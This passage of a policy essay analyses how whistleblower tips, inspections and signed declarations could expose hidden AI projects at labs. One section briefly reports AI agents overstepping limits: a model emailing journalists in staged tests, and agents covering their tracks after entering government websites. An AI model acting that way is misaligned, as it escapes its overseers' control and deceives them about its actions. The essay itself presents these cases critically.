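Western governments had suspicions, particularly after anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The West had no senior witness from Biopreparat until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. He described a much bigger program than Western analysts had assumed, including work on antibiotic-resistant plague. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, reached the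 United States in 1992 and described industrial-scale production of anthrax and smallpox. That year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the program had existed.

Pasechnik defected about 16 years after Biopreparat was created. If 30,000 people had known the truth and each had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the first report would probably have come within days. If 30,000 people knew and, as Grimes assumes, there was an even chance of exposure by the end of the period, each person's annual chance of reporting (q) was only 1.4 in a million. But most of the staff didn't know the whole truth, because the program was heavily compartmentalized and used cover stories about vaccines and defense. If 500 people understood it, q was still only about 90 in a million. For q to have been 1 percent, only four people could have known.

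This doesn't mean q would be as low at a lab in California. A Soviet scientist who wanted to report the program had no independent authority at home to tell, could rarely travel abroad, and risked prison or worse, whereas an engineer in California can email the state's attorney general. The Soviet program is also an extreme example that attracts attention partly because it stayed hidden for so long, just as Beri and Baker's cases attract attention because somebody spoke up. The Soviet case is more relevant to a secret AI project run by an authoritarian government, where a treaty body might have to wait for a defector. For such projects, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

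### How a lab could reduce the odds

A lab has legal ways to make tips less likely, and it may adopt most of them for ordinary business reasons.

Compartmentalization reduces the number of insiders who know about a project, especially when the research needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. A handful of people could do such work without involving the data center staff. Testing an idea at full scale takes far more computing power and usually involves more people, who might ask what the test is for.

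The lab can also choose who joins a secret project. If managers pick 20 loyal employees from a group of 200, the average q probably falls along with n. If q drops from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, the two changes together cut the chance of a report in a year from 87 percent to 4 percent, though each might look like sensible security on its own.

Monitoring makes reporting riskier. Many companies already use software that records what employees do on their work devices and flags attempts to copy sensitive files. AI makes these records easier to search. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal documents to measure how much of its research its Claude model was doing. A lab could use similar methods to look for an employee who had contacted an overseer. Even if no lab does so, employees who suspect it may keep quiet, and they have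 some reason to be cautious after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026.

High pay gives insiders more to lose by speaking up. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. They also describe AI as a tight-knit industry, in which a whistleblower could lose friends as well as job offers. But wealth can make reporting easier. An engineer who has already sold $5 million of shares has much less to lose by being fired than a colleague whose shares vest next year.

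The effect of ideological commitment is harder to predict. An employee who thinks her lab must stay ahead of a reckless competitor could see secrecy as a duty. Another may have joined because she worries about dangerous AI, and that worry could lead her to report. Moral conviction was the most common motive among the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied. The first kind of employee is probably more common on a secret project, because its leaders would try to avoid recruiting the second.

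### What a whistleblower office could do about it

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office, most of which aim to raise q. They suggest paying whistleblowers a larger share of the penalties than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent, unless the penalties are very high, because AI engineers who report give up lucrative careers. The reward should always be smaller than the penalty, though, or a lab and an employee could break a rule together, collect the reward and split the profit.

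They also want a ban on retaliation, which the office would ideally enforce without waiting for a complaint, and witness protection for people who face threats of violence. Employees should be able to report anonymously, through a lawyer or a secure website. The office would need good cybersecurity and enough staff to read the tips. Press releases, mandatory training and endorsements from officials and industry leaders would make employees aware of the office and help them trust it.

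The last recommendation is an advice service for employees who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation. This could raise n as well as q, because an engineer who knows that a model exists but can't tell whether hiding it is illegal might become a useful witness after a short conversation.

None of this would fully overcome pressures that silence a whole team at once. An order from leadership to report might do more. In 1973 the director of the CIA, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites this as a precedent for what leaders could do under an AI treaty. Such an order makes reporting an act of loyalty. A chief executive who is running the secret project won't give one, but a board or a government could.

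### Fewer people, more agents

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do much of the work once done by people who could witness hidden activity. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, figures Anthropic published in September 2026 show that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervised. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude at least collaborated closely with people. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time.

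Every task that Claude led still had a human supervisor, and Anthropic reported no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously, so the 26 percent does not mean that 26 percent fewer people know about each project. The figures also come from Anthropic itself. But the trend is bad for anyone relying on tips. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. With a q of 1 percent, if a secret project that once took 200 people takes 20, the chance of a report falls from 87 to 18 percent, and if it takes two, the chance falls to 2 percent.

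An overseer may not know how far a particular lab has automated its AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that public information about this automation is patchy and comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

Outside evaluators could report some of what employees don't. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several independent organizations and give them access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators wouldn't share the employees' financial interest in the company, so they should face less pressure to stay silent. But "comparable" access may not include a project that most employees can't see.

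### Could the AI systems report wrongdoing?

If AI agents do a lab's work, they also handle the evidence of any wrongdoing, so one proposal is to let them report it themselves. For example, an agent that trained an unlisted model or drafted a false summary for the state could message the overseer.

AI models are technically capable of reporting wrongdoing themselves. In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes emailed journalists or law enforcement about serious wrongdoing that the testers had staged, when it had access to email and instructions to take initiative. Anthropic described this behavior as a risk.

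The obvious weakness of relying on AI agents to report is that the lab controls them. It can train a model not to report, block its access to email or divide a task so that no agent sees anything suspicious. Having 30,000 agents adds little protection if they all run on the same model, because one change to its training could stop all of them from reporting. They are therefore much less useful than 30,000 people who each decide for themselves.

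False reports would be another problem. An agent often can't verify what it reads, and a prankster or a rival could feed it forged documents. It might also mistake a safety test for a crime. Even a tiny error rate would produce many false reports. Raj writes that Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August and that its automated monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which only about 50 reach a human. These systems look for misbehavior by agents rather than by Anthropic, but an overseer who received reports from every lab's agents would have a similar sorting problem.

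Having AI models report wrongdoing also raises a safety objection. Developers are trying to build systems that stay within the limits people set, and a model that secretly contacts outsiders because it disapproves of its instructions breaks those limits. It might be right about the wrongdoing and still be dangerous, since the same disposition could lead it to act on a mistaken judgment. OpenAI's agents covered their tracks after getting into government websites in 2026, so it would be unwise to assume that an agent will report honestly.

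A more limited arrangement avoids some of these difficulties. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that, under a treaty restricting AI research, an AI system screen all the code at major labs and report only possible violations to inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. The lab would know about the system and have agreed to it, and humans would check what it flagged. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the system received all the code and that nobody had tricked it. The same paper notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring employees. The screening would be a kind of audit rather than a tip, and a lab could defeat it by keeping a secret project on computers the system can't access.

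### Would a report come in time?

A report can come after the activity has ended. Most of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first spoke up within a year of discovering the problem, but ongoing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. In a quarter of the 19 cases with a known end date, it lasted about eight years or more. Even the typical fraud that a tip exposed in ACFE's survey had lasted 12 months.

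AI development moves quickly by comparison. The share of research that Claude led at Anthropic rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 on a test of reproducing published research results, and that fifteen months later the test had become too easy to be useful. A model that was alarming when a lab hid it could be ordinary by the time an overseer hears about it, and the lab may already have used it to build several successors.

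With 200 witnesses and a q of 1 percent, the formula gives an even chance of a report within about four months. With 20 witnesses, it takes almost three and a half years to reach an even chance. If those 20 people spend four months on a secret training run, the chance that one of them reports it before the run ends is about 6.5 percent.

How much a late report matters depends on what the lab is hiding. If engineers are still using the fourth model a year later, the overseer can inspect it and question the people who left it off the list. If the tip concerns a training run that ended last spring, the overseer can impose a penalty but can't stop the model from being trained. Regular private meetings with staff could shorten the delay by giving a deadline to employees who keep postponing the difficult decision of whether to report.

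## What can an overseer learn from a tip, or from silence?

A tip can make an unlikely suspicion worth investigating. Silence is reassuring only if many people would know about a hidden project and could safely report it. In the example below, a tip raises the probability that a lab is hiding a project from 5 percent to 44 percent, while a year of silence lowers it from 5 percent to only 3.6 percent. The overseer still has to check whether a tip is true, preferably without revealing who sent it. The SEC received accurate warnings about Bernard Madoff's fraud for years but never checked them properly.

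### How far a tip should change the overseer's estimate

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a lab is hiding a project. If the lab is hiding one, there is a 30 percent chance that someone sends a tip within a year. If it isn't, there is still a 2 percent chance of a tip, because an employee might misunderstand something or want to cause trouble.

Now imagine 1,000 such labs. Fifty are hiding a project, and 15 of those produce a tip. The other 950 are honest, but 19 of them produce a tip anyway. The overseer receives 34 tips, of which 15 are true, or 44 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

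P(hidden | tip) = (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.44

For a year without a tip, the calculation is:

P(hidden | silence) = (0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 0.036

A tip is much stronger evidence than silence because it is 15 times as likely at a lab with a hidden project as at one without. Silence is common at both kinds of lab (70 percent with a hidden project, 98 percent without), so it is only weak evidence that a lab has none. If such projects had a 90 percent chance of producing a tip, a silent year would lower the probability of a hidden project to about 0.5 percent.

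The table shows how both results depend on the number of people who know, assuming each has a 1 percent chance of reporting in a year.

| People who know | Chance of a tip if the lab is hiding a project | Probability of a hidden project after a tip | Probability after a year of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 18% | 32% | 4.2% |
| 35 | 30% | 44% | 3.6% |
| 200 | 87% | 70% | 0.7% |
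| 230 | 90% | 70% | 0.5% |

If only two people know about a hidden project, a tip is no more likely than it would be at an honest lab, so the overseer learns nothing from silence. The same is true if 200 people know but all of them are afraid to speak. The overseer therefore needs separate evidence about how safe the lab's staff feel speaking up before treating silence as reassuring.

Additional years of silence are weaker evidence against a hidden project than they seem. If the staff had an independent 30 percent chance of sending a tip each year, five silent years would lower the probability of a hidden project to about 1 percent. But suppose there is a 50 percent chance that fear of losing their shares keeps everyone quiet for all five years, and otherwise a 60 percent chance of a tip each year. The chance of a tip in the first year is still 30 percent, but five silent years lower the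 probability of a hidden project only to about 2.9 percent.

The 44 percent figure depends heavily on the rate of false tips. If 10 percent of honest labs produced one, a tip would raise the probability of a hidden project to only 14 percent. The calculation also treats all tips alike, which an overseer shouldn't do. A message that names the cluster, the project's code name and its manager is very hard to produce by mistake. If 10 percent of hidden projects and 0.1 percent of honest labs led to a tip that specific, receiving one would raise the probability to 84 percent.

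A second tip would raise the original 44 percent to 92 percent if the two sources were independent. They often won't be, because two engineers may have heard the same rumor. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) describes a subtler problem. In its model, a person in power may commit crimes against several people, each of whom decides whether to report. When the punishment is far larger than the benefit of the crime, each victim is more willing to report if she expects others to. Her report then depends partly on what she expects of them, and the reports can contain almost no information.

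The model doesn't fit a hidden AI project exactly, because the lab's engineers would all be witnesses to the same project rather than victims of separate crimes. The model is still a good reason to ask each source what she saw herself and whether she has discussed it with colleagues. One of the model's remedies is a smaller punishment, which conflicts with Beri and Baker's argument that penalties for AI violations would have to be large.

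### From a tip to evidence

At 44 percent, the overseer has good reason to investigate but far too little evidence to punish anyone. Suppose the tip comes from an engineer at the lab with the unlisted fourth model. She writes that the model runs on a cluster in Oregon and that her colleagues use it every day.

The overseer should start by asking how the engineer knows about the model. Someone who uses it every day is a better source than someone who heard about it from a colleague. If the engineer has given her name, the overseer can compare her claimed job with her publications and social media, and ask technical questions that a person in that job could answer. Baker and colleagues suggest these checks to confirm that a lab has sent the right employees for interviews, but they work here too, and they don't alert the lab. The overseer also has to consider innocent explanations. For example,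 the "fourth model" could be one of the three listed models under an internal code name.

Some evidence may disappear quickly, since companies routinely delete old logs. The overseer could order the lab to preserve them, but an order that mentioned Oregon would reveal to managers what the tip was about. An order covering every cluster would reveal less. The engineer can describe where the records are, but she shouldn't search files she has no reason to open. Doing so might break the law, and the lab could identify her from its access logs.

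Other companies may also hold useful records. A cloud provider knows how many chips the lab rents, and a power company knows how much electricity the cluster uses. Suppose power records don't match the declared work at 60 percent of labs with a hidden project and at 10 percent of honest ones. A mismatch would raise the probability of a hidden project from 44 to 83 percent. Matching records would lower it to 26 percent. That is still five times the original estimate, so a single clean check shouldn't end the investigation.

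When the overseer does approach the lab, it can hide the important question among others. It might request a year of chip allocation records for all the lab's clusters and ask 40 employees, including the engineer, the same ten questions.

Baker and colleagues list ways to respond to ambiguous evidence, in increasing order of severity. An overseer can ask for clarification, concentrate its checks on the suspicious site, use more intrusive methods, or demand that the lab switch off some of its chips during the investigation. It can also impose part of a penalty, so that a lab can't get away with a large violation by splitting it into several ambiguous ones. Asking for clarification is a sensible first step after an odd sensor reading, but it may be a mistake after a tip because it warns the lab and endangers the source.

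A shutdown can be justified even when the tip is more likely false than true. For example, if a shutdown costs $20 million and there is a 44 percent chance of a hidden project, it is worthwhile as long as it would prevent more than about $45 million of harm if the project exists.

### Who can demand records or enter a building?

California's attorney general can subpoena documents and testimony before he files a lawsuit, as Rob Bonta did with OpenAI in September 2026. If a company refuses, he has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. He can't enter a data center on his own authority, and SB 53 sets up no inspections. A search warrant generally requires probable cause to believe the search will find evidence of a crime, but SB 53 punishes violations with civil penalties. Once he has sued, he can ask to inspect premises during the ordinary exchange of evidence, but by then the lab has had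 plenty of warning.

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. If those aren't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, with access that can extend to the source code. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. As adopted in 2024, the Act's provisions on general-purpose models don't let the Commission search offices, though it can do so in competition cases. A lab could also argue that the provisions don't cover a model it uses only internally.

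So neither authority could enter the Oregon cluster the day after a tip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would come closer to allowing this. Credible information about dangerous AI work could lead to a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That is too little time to move a data center, but enough to delete files.

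A larger weakness is that the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. The United States and China would be its first members, so each could apparently block an inspection of itself. The treaty banning chemical weapons doesn't let a country refuse a challenge inspection, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that no country has ever requested one.

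### Good warnings that the SEC failed to check

Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones while pretending to trade shares and options. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst at another firm, worked mostly from information about the fund's claimed returns and strategy and concluded that the reported results were impossible.

Markopolos sent versions of his analysis to the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud," listed about 30 warning signs. They included returns that were much too steady and claims of an unrealistic volume of options trading. It was an unusually good tip because the SEC could check its main claims without taking Markopolos's word for them.

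The SEC Office of Inspector General's 2009 report, *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, found that the agency had conducted three examinations and two investigations of Madoff or his firm, none of them thorough or competent. The enforcement staff who received the 2005 complaint were relatively inexperienced, didn't appreciate its analysis and doubted it almost immediately. They accepted Madoff's explanations even when his answers were evasive or contradictory. They could have exposed him by asking any one of several outside organizations whether he had made the trades. The fraud continued until he confessed in December 2008.

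The inspector general found no evidence that a financial or other improper connection to Madoff had influenced the staff's work. That makes the case more worrying for other agencies, since honest officials can make the same mistake. Staff had read the complaint and opened an investigation, so the volume of tips, now tens of thousands a year at the SEC, doesn't explain the failure.

An overseer of AI labs could fail in the same way. If an official responded to the engineer's tip by asking the lab whether it had a fourth model, and accepted a confident "no," the overseer would be worse off than before, because the record of an investigation that found nothing might lead staff to dismiss the next tip. Someone on the overseer's team has to know what a training run looks like in power data and which outside company's records would confirm it.

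### Investigating without exposing the source

An investigation can reveal that somebody talked, even if the overseer never mentions a tip. If inspectors visit only after a report, a lab that sees an inspector knows it has an informant. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a wrongdoer who can threaten to retaliate against a potential whistleblower if the authorities intervene. In the model, an authority that reacts too readily to reports makes those threats more effective and stops people from reporting at all.

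Suppose five people know about the fourth model, and the lab's leaders have threatened to cancel their shares if an inspector ever turns up. If the overseer inspects only after a tip, the five keep their shares by staying silent and are certain to lose them if one of them reports. If the overseer instead inspects half of all labs each year regardless of tips, plus every lab named in a tip, staying silent still leaves a 50 percent chance of an inspection. A report then raises the chance of punishment by 50 percentage points instead of 100. The threat also hurts the lab more, because it has to punish loyal employees whenever a routine inspection happens.

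Routine inspections also make it harder for the lab to tell whether anyone has talked. Suppose a tip about a particular lab arrives in 5 percent of quarters and always leads to an inspection. If the overseer also inspects in 15 percent of the other quarters, only about one in four inspections follows a tip. This requires almost four times as many inspections, though the extra ones may find or deter additional violations.

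The same reasoning implies that an overseer should sometimes do nothing after a report, but that would be reckless if the report concerned a dangerous model. Adding routine inspections therefore seems better than ignoring credible tips. Inspectors also have to behave the same way on routine visits as on visits prompted by a tip. If an inspector walks straight to the right cluster, the lab has good reason to suspect a tip, however many other sites she visited that year.

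Chassang and Padró i Miquel's result comes from theory rather than data on real agencies. The lab has to believe that the routine inspections happen, and a small office might not be able to afford enough of them. With only five suspects, a lab could also punish all five without needing to know which one had talked.

### Mistaken, malicious and excessive reports

Most false tips from insiders would probably be honest mistakes. A data center technician who sees thousands of busy chips may not know that the lab has already declared the work. Punishing such mistakes would also discourage accurate tips, so a penalty makes sense only for people who lie.

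Some reports will be malicious. A dismissed employee might want revenge, and a rival lab could try to tie up a competitor in investigations. Rewards also tempt people to invent violations. Baker and colleagues would limit this by paying only when the overseer can independently confirm the allegation, and Wasil and colleagues also propose financial incentives for verified information. Requiring confirmation removes most of the financial reason to lie, but it doesn't deter people who want revenge or sabotage. An overseer can protect honest labs by treating every tip as a lead to check rather than proof, and by keeping the accusation confidential until it has evidence.

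A true report can disclose too much. To prove that the fourth model exists, an engineer might copy its weights onto a drive and give the drive to the overseer. The overseer, which probably has weaker security than the lab, would then hold a file that criminals and foreign governments would want to steal. The lab would also have a legitimate complaint against the engineer.

Baker and colleagues propose that the lab and the overseer agree in advance on what a whistleblower may disclose. She could describe the suspected violation in general terms and say where to look for evidence. She would not be allowed to transfer models, data or code, except through technology that lets the overseer check a file without seeing its contents. For the fourth model, she might give its code name, its location and the date staff began using it.

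The two sides would also agree on what the overseer's staff may ask. If an interviewer pressed employees for details of how the lab trains its models, the employees could tell the lab, and the lab could object. These limits protect against a corrupt or overly curious overseer, which matters a lot if the interviewer works for a rival country. But the lab would help write the limits, so the overseer should make sure they allow questions such as whether the list includes every model.

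### Private visits for everyone

Baker and colleagues propose that staff regularly visit the overseer's building and that all visits last equally long. If most people left after 15 minutes and one engineer stayed for an hour, her managers could guess that she had reported something. With a fixed length, someone with a complicated story might need several visits to tell it.

They also describe a simple way for an employee to check the lab's declarations during a visit. The lab loads them onto a computer, and she reads the parts about her own work while a representative of each side supervises without being able to see the screen. This way, the overseer doesn't read the lab's secrets and the lab doesn't learn what she looked at. The overseer can take away only a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. It can use the hash to check whether the employee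 saw the same declarations that the lab submitted elsewhere.

Sending every employee to an interviewer may be impractical at the largest companies in the supply chain. Baker and colleagues mention the chipmaker TSMC and the cloud provider AWS, which have about 100,000 employees each, and suggest limiting visits there mainly to the most relevant staff. Interviewing all technical staff is manageable at AI labs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total. Two 15-minute visits each per year would take 2,500 hours, roughly the working time of two interviewers.

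If the overseer doesn't see everyone, the lab may try to choose whom the overseer sees. It could leave out the people on the secret project or send impostors in their place. The overseer can look for gaps by comparing the list of people with public information and with the number of people such work usually takes. An employee asked to pose as somebody else would also have something new to report.

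### Whistleblowers among other ways of checking

Five papers from 2024 to 2026 that propose ways to verify AI agreements all include whistleblowers, but only one ranks them against other methods.

Wasil and colleagues group whistleblowers with satellite images, energy monitoring, and customs and financial data as methods a government can use without the suspected country's permission. Inspections of data centers and AI developers, including interviews, need that permission. Wasil and colleagues expect any single method to miss some violations, and hope that one method's strengths will cover another's weaknesses.

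Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective, have strong precedents, and have many uses. Most of the approaches they review still need years of research. To find chips, though, they rely mainly on tracking the supply chain rather than on discovering secret data centers.

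Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work alone. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The methods that rely on people could start soonest, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal or convincing those accomplices are.

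*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* sorts 28 methods into four groups and ranks them. Whistleblowers come first among the eight methods for finding covert projects, ahead of intelligence gathering, interviews and international search warrants. Lie detectors are seventh, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. For organizations that have already declared themselves to inspectors, the top method is automated code review. This difference seems reasonable, because automated review only works on code that inspectors know about.

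This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The ranking reflects an informal judgment of benefits and drawbacks, and none of the papers measures how often insiders would expose a hidden AI project. The papers also aren't independent. Aaron Scher wrote or co-wrote three of them, and Wasil and colleagues credit Baker with suggesting regular in-person contact with employees.

### Making insiders choose between lying and speaking

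Declarations and interviews can produce tips as well as check them. An engineer who knows about the fourth model can keep it secret by doing nothing, unless someone asks her. Once an inspector asks whether she has used any model that isn't on the list, she has to lie, refuse to answer or tell the truth. Some people who would never have contacted the overseer will be unwilling to lie to an inspector in person.

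Suppose 20 people know about a hidden project, and asking each of them directly raises their individual chance of revealing it, deliberately or through a contradiction, from 1 to 5 percent. The chance that at least one of them reveals it rises from 18 to 64 percent. If the overseer initially thought there was a 5 percent chance that such a project existed, it can lower that estimate to 1.9 percent when the interviews reveal nothing, compared with 4.2 percent when nobody is asked and no tip arrives. Asking everyone therefore makes silence more informative, though the benefit would be smaller if the lab had coached all 20 to give the same answer.

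Written statements can have a similar effect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that at least five employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that their organization has no banned research underway or planned. It cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their company's accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. The paper acknowledges that signed statements would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent violator. Such a lab could choose signers who know nothing about the project.

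The overseer could prevent this by choosing the signers at random. If 20 of a lab's 500 engineers know about the fourth model and the overseer picks 50 to sign, there is about an 88 percent chance of picking at least one of the 20. A lab that expects this has to tell more people about the model, persuade someone to sign a false statement, or risk a refusal that the overseer will notice.

A false declaration can also give other employees a violation to report. Without one, they may have no violation to report under SB 53 if the lab had no duty to mention the model. But signing can make a potential whistleblower less likely to come forward later. An engineer who signed a false statement under pressure would have to admit doing so if she reported the model. The overseer could reduce this risk by letting people correct a statement privately within, say, 60 days without a penalty.
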